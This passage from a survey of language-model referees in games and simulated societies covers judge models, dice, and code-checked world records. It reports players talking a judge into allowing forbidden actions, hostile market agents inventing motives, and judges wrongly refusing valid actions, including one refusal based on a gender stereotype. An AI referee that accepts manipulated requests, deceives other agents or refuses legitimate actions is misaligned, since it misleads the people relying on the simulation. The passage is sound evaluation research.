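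These results are compatible with the acceptance rates. A refusal in this game costs the player almost nothing and comes with an explanation of what was wrong, which helps the player write a better version. Even against Gemma 2, somebody who tries five times has about one chance in three of getting a forbidden action through. With Llama 3.3, the chance is about seven in ten. Real players would probably do better, since they learn from each explanation and would drop an approach that isn't working. (The survey doesn't separate the answers by model, so it can't confirm this.)

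When agents can retry, the acceptance rate per attempt understates the problem for a test of cooperation, because an agent that keeps rephrasing a refused action has more chances to get it accepted. If two agents both want to steal, the more persistent one will steal more and may look less cooperative, even though they differ only in how long they keep trying.

### Arrows, ghosts and a character who may not go alone

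The judge also refused actions that it should have allowed. In one game, a character named Eolande tried to leave the group and explore the dungeon alone. The judge blocked this on the grounds that exploring alone was not advisable for a girl, but it allowed a male character to do the same thing. In another game, the judge refused to let Eolande shoot an arrow at a ghost because ghosts are not physical beings.

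These two errors have different causes. The ruling on the ghost rests on a sensible assumption about ghosts and arrows that doesn't hold in this game. Fantasy games often let players hurt ghosts with magic weapons, and Vanwichelen and Berlaimont describe this as a normal part of theirs. The ruling on Eolande repeats a stereotype from the model's training data and has no basis in the game's rules or the dungeon.

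In a game, the player sees the explanation and can complain. In a simulated society, the same bias could go unnoticed in the results. Suppose a researcher counts how often agents travel alone to trade with a neighbouring village. If the judge keeps turning back the female characters, the data will show women trading less and staying in groups, as if the agents had chosen to. A researcher who logged only the final events would never see the refused attempts.

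A third case began with an error by the narrator. A group had chosen *Star Wars* as its theme, and the narrator put a spaceship inside the dungeon as an enemy. The judge then forbade every sword attack, because a sword can't damage a spaceship. The heroes had to win the fight to continue. Vanwichelen and Berlaimont report that some players could not progress because the judge refused everything they tried. The strict judge made the story worse here because it checked the players' actions but not what the narrator added to the world.

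How common such refusals were depends on how the survey is read. The 2026 paper reports that most players played fairly and that every player met a refusal, and treats this as evidence that the judge is important for keeping the game consistent. The thesis concludes from the same survey that refusals often "felt unwarranted", because most players were playing honestly. The thesis's reading seems more natural. If most players weren't trying to cheat and all of them were refused anyway, either honest players often attempt impossible things by accident or the judge is too strict. Both are probably true to some extent, and nine questionnaires can't show how much each contributes.

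Developers who see these refusals will want to make the judge more relaxed, and developers who see the successful cheating will want to make it stricter. Both changes have a cost. Suppose the judge gives each attempt a plausibility score $x$ and accepts it if the score reaches a threshold $t$. The two error rates are

$$\text{false acceptance} = \Pr(x \ge t \mid \text{should fail}), \qquad \text{false refusal} = \Pr(x < t \mid \text{should be allowed})$$

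Raising $t$ can only lower the first rate and raise the second. Language models don't literally contain such a threshold, but a prompt that tells the judge to be strict, or to give players the benefit of the doubt, has much the same effect as raising or lowering it. A threshold could avoid both kinds of error if every legitimate attempt scored higher than every illegitimate one. But the scores overlap, because an inventive solution can look as odd as a cheat, and a cheat can look ordinary. For example, Dana's sale of twelve barrels of fish looks as plausible as any other sale in the market, even though the fish don't exist.

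The effect of a stricter judge also depends on how many attempts are legitimate. If 80 of 100 attempts are legitimate and 20 should fail, a relaxed judge might wrongly refuse 2 of the 80 and wrongly accept 10 of the 20, making 12 errors. A stricter prompt might reduce the false acceptances to 3 but raise the false refusals to 12, for a total of 15. The strict judge catches most of the cheating but makes more errors overall because legitimate attempts are so much more common. Which judge is better depends on which errors matter more. A storyteller would probably prefer the first. A researcher who measures theft might accept the second, but would then have to explain why so many legitimate trades failed.

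CriticaLLM's judge was easy to get around but also too strict, which suggests that a different threshold would not have fixed it. It lacked information. If its prompt had explained that weapons can hurt ghosts in this world, the false refusal would probably have disappeared without making any forbidden door easier to open. Vanwichelen and Berlaimont recommend this kind of change, along with different judges for different situations and refusals that suggest an acceptable alternative, though they had no time to build the last of these.

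Better information is the right remedy, but it weakens the original argument for the judge, which was that common sense would spare people from writing down how the world works. Each correction adds a rule that somebody had to write. Some of these rules, such as the one about chests and distance, concern facts that the program already stores and could check exactly. The judge is most useful for the remaining cases, and there may still be many of them in a world that closely resembles the real one.

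### Rating the difficulty and rolling a die

In tabletop games, when an attempt might work, the game master traditionally decides how hard it is, and a die roll determines whether it succeeds. With this method, the model would be asked how likely Ravi is to get the purse instead of whether he gets it.

Song, Zhu and Callison-Burch (2024), in *You Have Thirteen Hours in Which to Solve the Labyrinth*, built a game master of this kind with GPT-4, for a tabletop game that takes its setting from Jim Henson's film *Labyrinth*. When a character attempts something that could fail, the model chooses a difficulty from 2 to 6 and calls a small program that rolls a six-sided die. The attempt succeeds if the roll is at least as high as the difficulty. If one of the character's traits helps, the program rolls two dice and keeps the higher. If a flaw gets in the way, it keeps the lower. The chances follow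 from the rules:

| Difficulty | Ordinary roll | With a helpful trait | With a harmful flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 97% | 69% |
| 3 | 67% | 89% | 44% |
| 4 | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 5 | 33% | 56% | 11% |
| 6 | 17% | 31% | 3% |

Having a program roll the die matters. Vanwichelen and Berlaimont first let their language models produce dice rolls and damage figures, and found the values incoherent and impossible to reproduce. In versions of Song and colleagues' game without the dice program, the players announced that they were rolling, the game master announced that it was waiting for the result, and the game stopped.

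If the model rates Ravi's theft at difficulty 5, $s$ is one in three, or a little over one in two if Ravi is known for quick hands. The roll does not depend on whether the story needs a chase. The rating also goes into the record, so a researcher can compare it with the rating for a theft at night or from a locked house, and object that 5 is too low for a crowded market at noon. A narrator's paragraph gives the researcher no number to dispute. Deciding whether anyone notices the theft takes a second rating and a second roll.

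The model's leniency can still affect the result at two points. It may choose too low a difficulty, or it may decide that the attempt doesn't need a roll. If it grants the theft outright with probability $g$ and calls for an ordinary roll at difficulty $d$ with probability $r$, then

$$s = g + r\,\frac{7-d}{6}$$

and in the remaining cases it refuses outright. Suppose the right rating is 5. If one theft in ten skips the roll and the rest go to the dice, $s$ rises from 33% to 40%. If the model also rates the theft at 3 because the player described it confidently, $s$ becomes 70%. Fair dice do nothing to correct an unfair rating.

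In one of Song and colleagues' transcripts, a troll named Noby is using a golden key as a toothpick, and a player, Kyle, tries to persuade him to hand it over by warning him about putting sharp objects in his mouth. Another player announces, in the game master's voice, that the difficulty is 5. A third tries to help by inspiring respect, and a fourth offers to listen to the troll's tooth-picking for clues. The game master lowers the difficulty to 3 for teamwork, Kyle rolls a 5, and the troll gives up the key. The evaluator gave this response the lowest score because the fourth player's help was ridiculous and the game master had called for a roll without questioning it. The game master also failed to object when a player set the difficulty, which is the game master's job.

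The silly help didn't change the result that time, because a roll of 5 would also have succeeded at difficulty 5. But it doubled the chance of success from one in three to two in three, which would matter a great deal over many games.

This transcript came from a version of the game that had the dice program but no programs for updating the record of characters and objects. Song and colleagues quote feedback that this version often allowed unrealistic moves too easily, without determining whether they were reasonable. The table may be part of the reason, because an ordinary roll succeeds one time in six even at the highest difficulty. At that rating, a player without a bazooka who rolls to find one will succeed about once in every six tries. Dice only work for actions that have already passed some other plausibility check, so a referee also needs to be able to refuse or allow an action without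 a roll.

Song and colleagues also compared six versions of their game master across 24 scenes, with GPT-4 playing the characters as well. Seven people rated the transcripts on several scales, including reliability, which covered how firmly the game master rejected invalid actions. On a scale from 1 to 5, the full version, with dice and record-keeping programs, scored 3.95 for reliability. The version with dice alone scored 3.65, and a version with no programs, which saw the records only at the start of the game, scored 3.86. Neither score differed significantly from the full version's, so the study gives no good evidence that dice make a referee more reliable. The full version did score clearly better than the one without programs for consistency with earlier events.

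The version without programs may have scored highly partly because it often recited the rules and corrected players. Song and colleagues observe that this made it seem stricter, whether or not its corrections were right. In one example, a knight named Sir Lukas offers a friend an enchanted quill from his inventory, and the game master wrongly replies that he doesn't have one. The evaluator still gave the response 5 out of 5 for reliability. People who read a transcript tend to notice when a ridiculous action succeeds, but a confident false refusal looks like good refereeing unless they check the inventory. Studies that rely on such ratings will therefore probably undercount false refusals.

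Dice are also the wrong tool when another agent should make the decision. The game master plays Noby the troll, so a roll is a fair way to settle whether Noby gives in. If a separate agent plays the village elder, a roll could reasonably settle whether Mara speaks well, or whether the elder hears her over the noise of the hall, but not what the elder answers.

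## The case for keeping the facts and rules in code

CriticaLLM's program tracks where every character stands, but a language model decides whether a character is close enough to a chest to open it. On the third view of refereeing, the program should decide this, because it can calculate the distance exactly from the recorded positions, and a player can't change those positions by rewording a request. More generally, this view holds that a language model should never rule on a fact that a program can record. The program should store the fact, check each attempt against it and make any change itself.

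Game developers often reach this view through practice. *Implementing game mechanics*, a lesson on building games with language models, compares a tracked inventory to the sheet of paper on which a human game master lists the players' items to avoid having to recall several hours of play. But models also make mistakes when they don't have to remember anything. *Codified Finite-state Machines for Role-playing* (2026) gives them a starting state, a sequence of events, and written rules for how a character changes, such as what happens when Mario picks up a mushroom or a goomba hits him, and asks for the final state. The paper uses their mistakes to argue for turning such rules into code.

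### How PAYADOR handles an attempt

Older text games kept their facts in code, but they also needed a programmed routine for each action, so players had to guess which verbs the game accepted. Góngora and colleagues built PAYADOR in response to failures like the bazooka. It keeps the facts in code but drops the routines for each action. Players can attempt anything in any words, and the designers fix only how the world can change.

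The record contains items, locations and characters, each with a few structured attributes and a list of ordinary sentences. For a mage called Mary, the program stores her location (a hill) and her possessions (a sword and an apple) as structured data. It stores her other details as sentences: she is tall, she can cast lightning bolts, and she has loved climbing since she was a little girl. Góngora and colleagues structure only the facts that consistency depends on, because nobody could list every detail of a person as data.

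At the start of a turn, the program describes in simple sentences the part of the world that the player can see or reach. It adds the player's input, instructions and some worked examples, and sends all this to a language model (Google's Gemini). The model predicts what has changed, rather than just continuing the story. It reports in a fixed format which objects moved, which blocked passages opened, and whether the player went somewhere else. The program then compares these predictions with its record and updates it. The next turn starts from the updated record, not from a transcript of the game.

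In symbols, with $w_t$ for the world state and $a_t$ for the attempted action, the design is roughly

$$\hat{\Delta}_t \sim p(\cdot \mid r(w_t), a_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = \text{Apply}\big(w_t, \{\delta \in \hat{\Delta}_t : \text{Valid}(\delta, w_t)\}\big)$$

Here $r$ turns the record into sentences, $\hat{\Delta}_t$ is the set of changes that the model proposes, and $\delta$ is any one of them. Concordia's event formula also samples from a model, but the sampled sentence immediately counts as true. In PAYADOR, only the proposed changes that pass the check $\text{Valid}$ are applied to the world.

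Góngora and colleagues tried a version of the bazooka exchange on their system. The player stands in a mansion hall with an apple and types "I leave the bazooka I have on the floor". Gemini predicts that the bazooka is now in the hall, which is much the same mistake AI Dungeon made. But the program finds no bazooka in the player's inventory and leaves the world unchanged. On the next turn the model receives a fresh description with no bazooka in it, and the mistake has no further effect on the record.

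But the player has already read that the bazooka falls on the floor, because the model wrote that sentence together with its prediction and the check covers only the prediction. This is a small contradiction in a game for one person, but in a simulated society a bystander's agent might read the sentence and run away, which is a valid move. The bazooka would then affect the simulation even though it never entered the record.

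A second demonstration went worse. A soldier in a cellar takes "the toy hammer" and a note, and the model correctly identifies the toy as the green hammer, because one sentence describing it includes the word "toy". Then the player tries to enter the locked kitchen without a key and succeeds.

The design of the record helps explain the difference. A player can drop a bazooka only if they hold one, and the program can look that up. In the kitchen example, PAYADOR's record listed blocked locations but had no field for what would unblock them. The system relied on the model's common sense to decide whether the player had done enough to get through, and the model's answer was wrong. Góngora and colleagues leave open whether a better prompt would help or whether the system needs more machinery. Both examples were hand-picked from a system its designers call a proof of concept, so they illustrate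 the method but don't measure how well it works.

### Eight players and three kinds of change

In 2026 the same group tested an improved version with eight players, four in English and four in Spanish (Góngora, Chiruzzo and colleagues, *World-State Transformations for Neuro-symbolic Interactive Storytelling*). In each language, two played with Gemini 1.5 Flash and two with Llama 3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. The model read each input and proposed which transformations to run. A transformation is a programmed routine that makes its own consistency checks before changing the record. The three available were moving an item, unblocking a location and moving the player.

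Everyone played two short scenarios. In one, a girl called Emma has to find her pet turtle in a locked garden and bring it to the kitchen. In the other, a South American cowboy called Venancio has to free a prisoner. His magic can summon a giant wave to put out a wall of fire, and he must then solve a riddle to open the cell. All eight players finished both. The researchers went through every turn by hand and counted the errors:

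| Error | Turtle scenario | Prisoner scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong about moving an item | 15 | 1 |
| Model wrong about unblocking a location | 1 | 6 |
| Model wrong about moving the player | 2 | 5 |
| Program made the changes in the wrong order | 7 | 0 |
| Program kept no memory of an earlier detail | 1 | 0 |

The paper doesn't report these counts as a share of turns, so they don't give an error rate. Two players for each combination of model and language are also too few to compare models. The individual cases are more informative.

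When one player tried to improvise an object that wasn't in the record, the item check worked as intended and the program didn't move the object. But two other players, one with Gemini and one with Llama, got into the cell after giving wrong answers to the riddle. The program stored the correct answer but left the model to compare it with the player's. The prompt included that answer, along with instructions to be sure that the player had met the condition for opening a blocked passage, "for example by using a key or solving a puzzle", and not to assume that the player's input made sense.

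Comparing the answers in code would have stopped both players. It would also have rejected correct answers in unexpected words, and the turtle scenario gives an idea of how often that might happen. The world description included Emma's nickname for her turtle, Hojita. Many players used it, and the model sometimes copied it into its proposal. The program had no object called Hojita, so it refused to move the turtle. This nickname caused all 15 item errors in that scenario. They were false refusals of ordinary actions, and they make up half of the model's 30 errors across both scenarios. A list of alternative names would fix the problem once somebody noticed it.

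The ordering errors also affected honest players. The program always moved items first, then unblocked locations, then moved the player. If someone typed that Emma walks to the kitchen and puts the turtle down there, the program could not carry out the sentence as written, because it required moving Emma before the turtle.

Because players could write freely, some found solutions that the designers hadn't planned. One bypassed the garden's lock by entering through a window mentioned in the world description. Another tried to summon the wave by playing Venancio's guitar. The model did not propose unblocking the passage, and the researchers counted this as an error because the character has the power and the guitar is a reasonable way to use it. A third player also tried the guitar, with a tune called "the call of the water", and the researchers recorded no unblocking error in that session.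 So a model that only proposes changes can still treat similar ideas inconsistently, and code that vetoes bad proposals can't supply a good one that the model failed to make.

### Letting the model call the functions

Song and colleagues took a related approach in their Labyrinth game master. Besides the dice roller, they gave the model 13 functions, small programs that, for example, add an item to an inventory, use an item, create a character or place an object in the scene. With function calling, the model writes a request that names a function and fills in its details. The game software runs the function and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there.

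In one of their examples, a character owns a Super Strength potion and asks to drink a Super Speed potion. The model calls the function for using an item, and the call fails because the function doesn't find that potion. The model receives this result before it narrates the outcome. This is an advantage over the original PAYADOR, where the check came after the story of the falling bazooka had been written.

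The weakness is that the model chooses when to call a function. If it narrates a change without making the call, the record doesn't change and no error appears. Song and colleagues measured this with 30 tests, each with a starting state, a piece of dialogue and the correct state afterwards. Averaged over three trials, the version with all the functions produced the correct state 42% of the time. The version without the dice function did so 46% of the time, and GPT-4 rewriting the state without any functions did so 27% of the time. In one failure, a giant machine fires a canister of sleeping gas. The game master rolled dice for several players and narrated the results but never added the canister to the scene.

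The tests concentrate on moments when something should change, so they are probably harder than ordinary play. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones probably call functions more reliably. Still, the functions clearly helped, and more than half of the updates were wrong even with them.

A record protects a simulation only if the code also controls what goes into it. Another gap would therefore remain even with a better model, because the game master can call the function that adds an item whenever a player wants a new one, and the published list describes no check on where the item comes from. If the player without a Super Speed potion claims to have one in a side pocket, and the model believes this and adds it, the next attempt to drink the potion will pass the inventory check even though the same model has just invented it.

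### Permission to change the world

Huang, Li and Fang (2026), in *Orchestrated Reality*, put such controls at the centre of their design. The world is a set of files in JSON, a common text format for structured data, with separate files for things like towns, characters and quests. One program owns the files, and every change goes through four stages. The program gathers the relevant facts (plan), and a model returns a piece of narration and a list of proposed changes (diff). The program then tests each proposal (validate) and writes the ones that pass into the files (apply). A proposal passes only if

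$$\text{Valid}(\delta) = \text{SchemaOK}(\delta) \wedge \text{PermOK}(\delta, c) \wedge \text{RuleOK}(\delta, \mathcal{R})$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". The change must have the right format, it must lie within the set $c$ of things that the actor may alter, and it must satisfy the game's rules $\mathcal{R}$.

In their worked example, a player in a town square walks into a tavern. The model describes the smell of ale and the barkeep, and proposes setting the player's position to the tavern. The program accepts the change because position is a valid field, the tavern is a valid value, players may change their own position, and no rule requires a skill check to enter a public tavern. It then updates the file and logs the event with a digital fingerprint of the world before and after, so that a developer can later trace every change.

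The permission test is the most useful addition for a simulated society. Mara's claim to have convinced the village elder would pass a test of physical plausibility. But if the elder's decision is stored in a field that only the elder's agent may change, the program will reject Mara's change however well she words it. Huang and colleagues haven't built this case; their system serves one human player, and they leave characters with independent minds to future work.

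As in PAYADOR, nothing checks the narration. The model writes it and proposes changes in a single call, and the validation covers only the changes. Details without a field can change by mistake. Over a 24-turn session, one character's missing finger moved from one hand to the other. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that no set of rules will cover everything.

The evidence for the system is slight so far. About five people used it informally over three months. From the logs, the developers picked 15 incidents that show it working. Nine illustrate the coordination of several models, five illustrate memory, and only one illustrates the checked updates. The developers also ran a small pilot comparison with simpler systems, but their model judge's scores varied too much to report an effect. A proper study with players is still being planned. One of its hypotheses is that a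 narrated refusal makes players feel that their actions have consequences, which the Danish experiments with redirection make plausible.

### One sale, checked against the record

Dana's sale of twelve barrels of fish to Ravi for forty coins shows what a consistency check adds. Let $F_D$ and $F_R$ be the barrels that Dana and Ravi hold, and $M_D$ and $M_R$ their coins. A sale of $q$ barrels for $p$ coins may go ahead only if

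$$F_D \ge q, \qquad M_R \ge p, \qquad \text{and both have agreed to } (q, p)$$

If all three conditions hold, the program makes four changes together:

$$F_D \to F_D - q, \quad F_R \to F_R + q, \quad M_R \to M_R - p, \quad M_D \to M_D + p$$

Ravi has forty coins and both agents have agreed, but Dana has no fish, so $F_D = 0$ and the first condition fails. The program rejects the whole sale and Ravi keeps the money.

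The same check prevents the opposite error, rejecting a valid sale. If Dana bought twelve barrels yesterday, then $F_D = 12$ and the sale goes through, even if the summary in the game master's prompt leaves out the purchase. Since a sale only moves barrels from one person to another, a researcher can add up all the fish at the end of a run and compare the total with what the agents caught minus what they ate. Any surplus points to a mistake in the program.

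The program has to check each action again as it executes it, because earlier actions in the same round may have changed the state. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026), a blueprint for simulated economies, describes a loop in which the environment checks whether the submitted actions are feasible, puts them in order, executes them and logs the result. Suppose Dana promises the same twelve barrels to Ravi and to a second buyer in the same round. If the program checks each sale only against the state at the start of the round, both pass, because Dana has twelve barrels at that moment. If it checks again as it executes each sale, the second one fails.

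The hardest step in checking that both have agreed is deciding what counts as agreement. If Dana writes "I could probably let them go for forty", that may or may not be an offer. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) avoids this problem by giving agents one tool for making an offer and another for sending a message, because free text often leaves it unclear whether a price is binding. In *TradeWar* (2026), six agents play countries that negotiate over tariffs. They argue in ordinary language but sign in a separate stage, and the environment executes only the signed terms.

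*Agentic Commerce World* (2026) applies the same separation to shopping. A buyer's agent may spend at most $100 on a grinder, and a merchant's agent may not accept less than $90. The agents make the decisions, a shared platform validates the transaction, and only the part of the program called the World can change the record. In all three designs, an agent cannot transfer goods through persuasion alone.

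### Lies and witnesses

Now suppose Dana does own twelve barrels, but the fish is a week old and Dana tells Ravi it came in this morning. If the program records when each barrel was filled, it can determine that the statement is false, but not whether Ravi believes it. If Ravi is a separate agent, the program doesn't need to determine that, because it can deliver the message and let Ravi's agent answer. The code should prevent the game master from writing that answer instead.

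In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) built a market that keeps its facts and rules in code. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 produce and barter three kinds of goods over 200 rounds. The program checks every production decision and trade against the rules and the inventories, and returns an explanation when one fails. The agents also send free-text messages, which nobody checks.

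Ng and Shen attacked this market with hostile agents that mention a real trade and invent a motive for it, for example that a partner has been saving its best rates for somebody else. An honest agent could confirm the trade but not the motive, because no ledger records whom a trader prefers. In rounds 51 to 100, honest agents made 1,367 trades with each other, 28.5% fewer than the 1,912 in a comparison run where the hostile agents followed a simple script. The lies don't account for the whole drop, because the attackers also flooded the market with bait offers.

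Each of these figures comes from a single run. Over the full 200 rounds, the attack lowered the honest agents' total gains by 13.3%, but an earlier, cruder attack appeared to raise them by 14%. Ng and Shen suggest that the earlier attackers ended up helping trade. Chance could also explain differences of this size. Even so, the attack shows that a perfect record of goods still allows plenty of deception.

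Theft is harder to divide up, because Dana's agent can't decide for itself whether Dana sees the hand on the purse. Something else has to determine what Dana observes. A program could record who is at the stall and apply a formula. If each of $n$ bystanders notices the theft with probability $b$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1 - (1 - b)^n$$

With ten bystanders, this gives 65% if $b$ is 0.1 and 89% if $b$ is 0.2. Nobody has measured $b$ for an imaginary market, and the assumption of independence is doubtful, since a crowd also hides what people's hands are doing. Writing the rule in code makes it the same for every thief, however the thief words the attempt, which matters for a fair test. But the number may still be wrong, and a wrong number will bias every run in the same direction.

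### A fixed menu of actions

In the strictest design, agents choose actions from a list, so their attempts need no interpretation. The United Nations University offers this option in its Concordia Simulation Builder, a web tool for setting up Concordia simulations without programming. A researcher can replace open-ended replies with named actions such as COOPERATE, VOTE_YES or INVEST, describe each one, attach a condition such as "only after round 3", and restrict some agents to part of the list. One ready-made template is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although both would do better by cooperating. Another is a farmers' market where the choices are BUY, SELL and HOLD.

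If an agent can only attempt an action by giving a single word from a list, it can't sway the referee with confident phrasing or circumstantial detail. But the builder puts that list into the text that sets the scene for the agents, and a model can depart from an instruction in its prompt. A careful experimenter would therefore also have code reject any reply that isn't on the list or that names an action whose condition isn't met.

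A similar caution applies to the builder's numbers. In one of its features, a language model reads the log after the simulation has finished and reconstructs the history of grounded variables, such as a budget. The resulting figures are a model's summary of the story, and they placed no limit on what the agents could spend during the simulation.

Giving agents a menu of actions also doesn't by itself restrain the game master. Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, ran 200 Concordia simulations to test whether GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, can infer what other people believe. In a typical case, one character asks another "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken, and the right response depends on which of them knows this. Each agent chose its action from four options, but the game master then wrote an event statement in free text and worked out how the event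 affected each character.

The effects often made little sense. GPT-4o-mini rated how well they fitted the scenario and the actions on a scale from 1 to 5, and the highest average in any group was 2.11. The same model had generated the effects, though two human annotators checked its ratings. In one example, the game master reasoned that a character had noticed his sister but left this out of the event statement, and the effects that followed no longer fitted the situation. These rulings were incoherent but not necessarily lenient, and the experiment dates from November 2024. Still, they show that limiting what agents can attempt doesn't limit what the narrator decides will happen as a result.

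When code also makes the rulings, no referee can be lenient. In Ng and Shen's market, an agent that receives an offer can accept, reject or defect, which means taking the goods without delivering anything in return. In the basic version, which has trade and talk but no safeguards, defecting always works and always appears in the victim's record of that partner. The acceptance probability $s$ for this kind of theft and the chance of discovery are therefore both exactly 1. Those values are no more realistic than a generous narrator's, but a reader can find them in the rules and object to them. For the runs with hostile agents, Ng and Shen used a version with a neutral mediator. If both sides hand a trade to the mediator, neither can defect, and $s$ for that trade is 0.

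### What a menu leaves out

This clarity comes at the expense of the freedom that made language models attractive as game masters. The designers wouldn't have put the window or the tune on the guitar on a menu, because they hadn't thought of them. An agent that can only choose COOPERATE or DEFECT can't apologise, ask a neighbour to hold the money or propose taking turns. If a test is meant to capture haggling and strikes, as the Concordia Contest was, a short menu excludes much of that behaviour.

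Menus may also suggest actions an agent wouldn't have considered. Ng and Shen's agents see the option to defect whenever an offer arrives, whereas an agent writing freely would first have to think of cheating. The two designs could therefore produce different rates of cheating even with the same model and rewards, and it isn't obvious which rate would better predict behaviour outside the experiment.

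PAYADOR lets players attempt anything but fixes the possible effects. The player could leave through the window because climbing through it, like walking through the door, ends with the player in the garden. But the record allows only three kinds of change, so it cannot show that a hammer has broken or that Laura, Emma's mother, is now angry. Góngora and colleagues chose this small set to keep the experiment under control. They would like later systems to create new parts of the world during play, as a human game master does when improvising. That would allow more of the players' ideas, but it would also bring back the problem of the potion in the side pocket unless new objects had to pass some check.

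The other drawback is that somebody has to write the rules, though a language model can do part of this too. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had a model read the rules of a board or card game and records of a few games played at random, then write a Python program that lists the legal moves and updates the state. An automatic procedure tested the program against the recorded games and returned any failures to the model for correction. The researchers tried this on ten games, including four they had invented so that the model couldn't have seen them before. In nine of the ten, players that used these programs to plan ahead matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly.

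The method uses the model's common sense before the game instead of during it, so people can inspect the result before anyone plays. The guarantee of legal moves holds only if the generated program is correct. Lehrach and colleagues could test their programs because each game had complete rules and recorded matches to compare them with. A simulated village has neither, so a model could write a function for stealing a purse at noon, but there would be no past games to check its odds against.

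## How often referees accept what they should refuse

Separate judges and programmed records take work to build, and that work is worthwhile only if an unassisted model often lets impossible attempts succeed. The bazooka and the bucket of water show that this can happen, but single transcripts don't show whether it happens in one impossible attempt out of three or one out of three thousand. They also don't show whether the leniency was limited to the models of 2023 and 2024 or persists in better models, in which case designers have to plan for it.

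### Two error rates

To measure leniency, an experimenter needs attempts whose correct rulings are known, including some that should succeed and some that should fail. The false acceptance rate $a$ is the share of impossible attempts that the referee accepts, and the false refusal rate $r$ is the share of possible attempts that it refuses. Neither rate means much alone, since a referee that refuses everything has a false acceptance rate of zero.

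Many studies report only accuracy, the share of all rulings that are correct. If $v$ is the share of attempts that are valid, then

$$\text{accuracy} = v(1-r) + (1-v)(1-a)$$

In ordinary play $v$ is high, because players mostly try things their characters can do. Suppose 90 attempts are valid and 10 are invalid. One referee accepts all 100. Another rejects 8 of the 10 invalid attempts, but also rejects 12 of the valid ones.

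| Referee | Valid attempts allowed (of 90) | Invalid attempts blocked (of 10) | Accuracy | False acceptance rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 0 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Checks, with mistakes | 78 | 8 | 86% | 20% | 13% |

The referee that accepts every action has the higher accuracy. When impossible attempts are rare, the false acceptance rate has so little weight in the formula that accepting all of them barely lowers accuracy.

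The attempts should also come in matched pairs. For example, Dana could offer Ravi twelve barrels of fish in the same words twice, once when the record shows that Dana has twelve barrels and once when it shows none. A referee that allows both sales is ignoring the record, while one that blocks both is reacting to something else, perhaps the wording or the price. Without matching, the impossible attempts may sound odd, and a referee could score well by rejecting whatever sounds odd, yet still allow a sale like Dana's when the record shows no barrels.

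Theft and persuasion need a different measure. Stealing a purse at noon should work occasionally, so neither accepting nor refusing a single attempt is wrong. The experimenter has to run the same attempt many times and compare the acceptance probability $s$ with a value agreed beforehand, or at least check that $s$ falls when a crowd arrives. Nearly all the available tests use attempts with one correct ruling.

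### Tests of game masters

*Skill Check*, the source of the burning door and the bucket, is an early direct test. In 2023 its researchers tested three chatbots without specially preparing them to be game masters: ChatGPT, Google's Bard and OpenAssistant, an open chatbot built on a 30-billion-parameter Llama model. They wrote five tests for each of three abilities and ran them in English and Spanish.

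| Ability | ChatGPT | Bard | OpenAssistant | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing an action that contradicts the situation | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 30 |
| Keeping track of items | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 30 |
| Keeping a map coherent | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 11 of 30 |

The 87% failure rate in the first row overstates how often the models accepted impossible actions. To pass, a model had to prevent the action and explain the contradiction, so a bare refusal counted as a failure. OpenAssistant also often produced nonsense unrelated to the story, which the scoring doesn't separate from leniency. Without OpenAssistant, the result is 3 passes out of 20, which is still very poor. All the actions in this test were impossible, so it gives no false refusal rate, and a model that rejected everything with a sensible-sounding reason would have had a perfect score.

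A referee can also rule wrongly because its record of the player's items is wrong, as the item test shows. A player takes a rope, a map and a key out of a backpack and leaves them on the floor, and the model narrates this correctly. But when the player asks what is in the backpack, the model lists the rope and the map again. If the player then tries to climb a wall with that rope, a referee that follows its own list will allow it. Being stricter with players wouldn't help, because the error is in the list.

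The researchers also noticed that the models constantly adjusted the story to whatever the player said or tried. Play seemed perfect as long as the player chose from the actions the model suggested, but it deteriorated when the model had to improvise. This limits what we can learn from *RPGBENCH* (2025), which tests language models as engines of text role-playing games. The model must decide which events occur, narrate them and update the state of the game, but it also gives the player a set of candidate actions. A player who picks from that set rarely tries anything the model should refuse.

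Sessions of Dungeons & Dragons in Concordia are closer to the simulated societies that researchers care about. Joshi and colleagues ran four experiments of ten sessions each, with Llama 3.1 8B as both the players and the game master. The game master had to rule on whether actions were valid and steer back any player who strayed far from the shared background. Three of the experiments were about a rat infestation in the cellar of a fantasy brewery, and the fourth was about a search for a missing otter. In the printed excerpts from the brewery sessions, one character takes out a laptop to review notes for a project proposal, and another's ship sails away from the coast of Somalia. Somalia appeared after the researchers deleted the fictional city's name from the prompt, apparently because the model filled the gap with a real place.

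These excerpts show that absurd events got into the story, but not what share of implausible attempts the game master accepted. The paper quotes no refused actions and doesn't report how many there were. Its labels describe what the characters did, with "only executed actions counted as valid". The count of disruptions would be the same whether the game master refused fifty attempts to use a laptop and accepted one, or accepted the only attempt anyone made. The excerpts also don't establish whether a player tried to use the laptop or the game master invented it.

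Joshi and colleagues responded by rewriting the goals and background that they gave to the players and the game master. This reduced disruptions for some characters, but not reliably. In the ten repeat sessions with the finished prompts, one character still took about 3 disruptive actions per session and about 7 that fitted the story, averaged over the middle half of the sessions. Where disruptions fell, the players may have attempted fewer strange actions, the game master may have ruled more strictly, or both.

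Later direct tests give lower rates of false acceptance. Berlaimont and colleagues report that their judge models usually spotted persuasive wording, and Vanwichelen and Berlaimont found in their thesis that these judges accepted 8% to 22% of forbidden actions, depending on the model. Better models don't explain the whole improvement since 2023, because the tasks also differed. The 2023 models had to notice the contradiction unprompted while narrating, whereas the later judges didn't have to tell a story and were told in their prompt that a door needs a key.

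### Worlds with a known next state

A game master that gives a player the bazooka is predicting a change in the world that shouldn't happen. Researchers have measured this kind of mistake in text games, where a program computes the true next state, so they can check the model's prediction against it.

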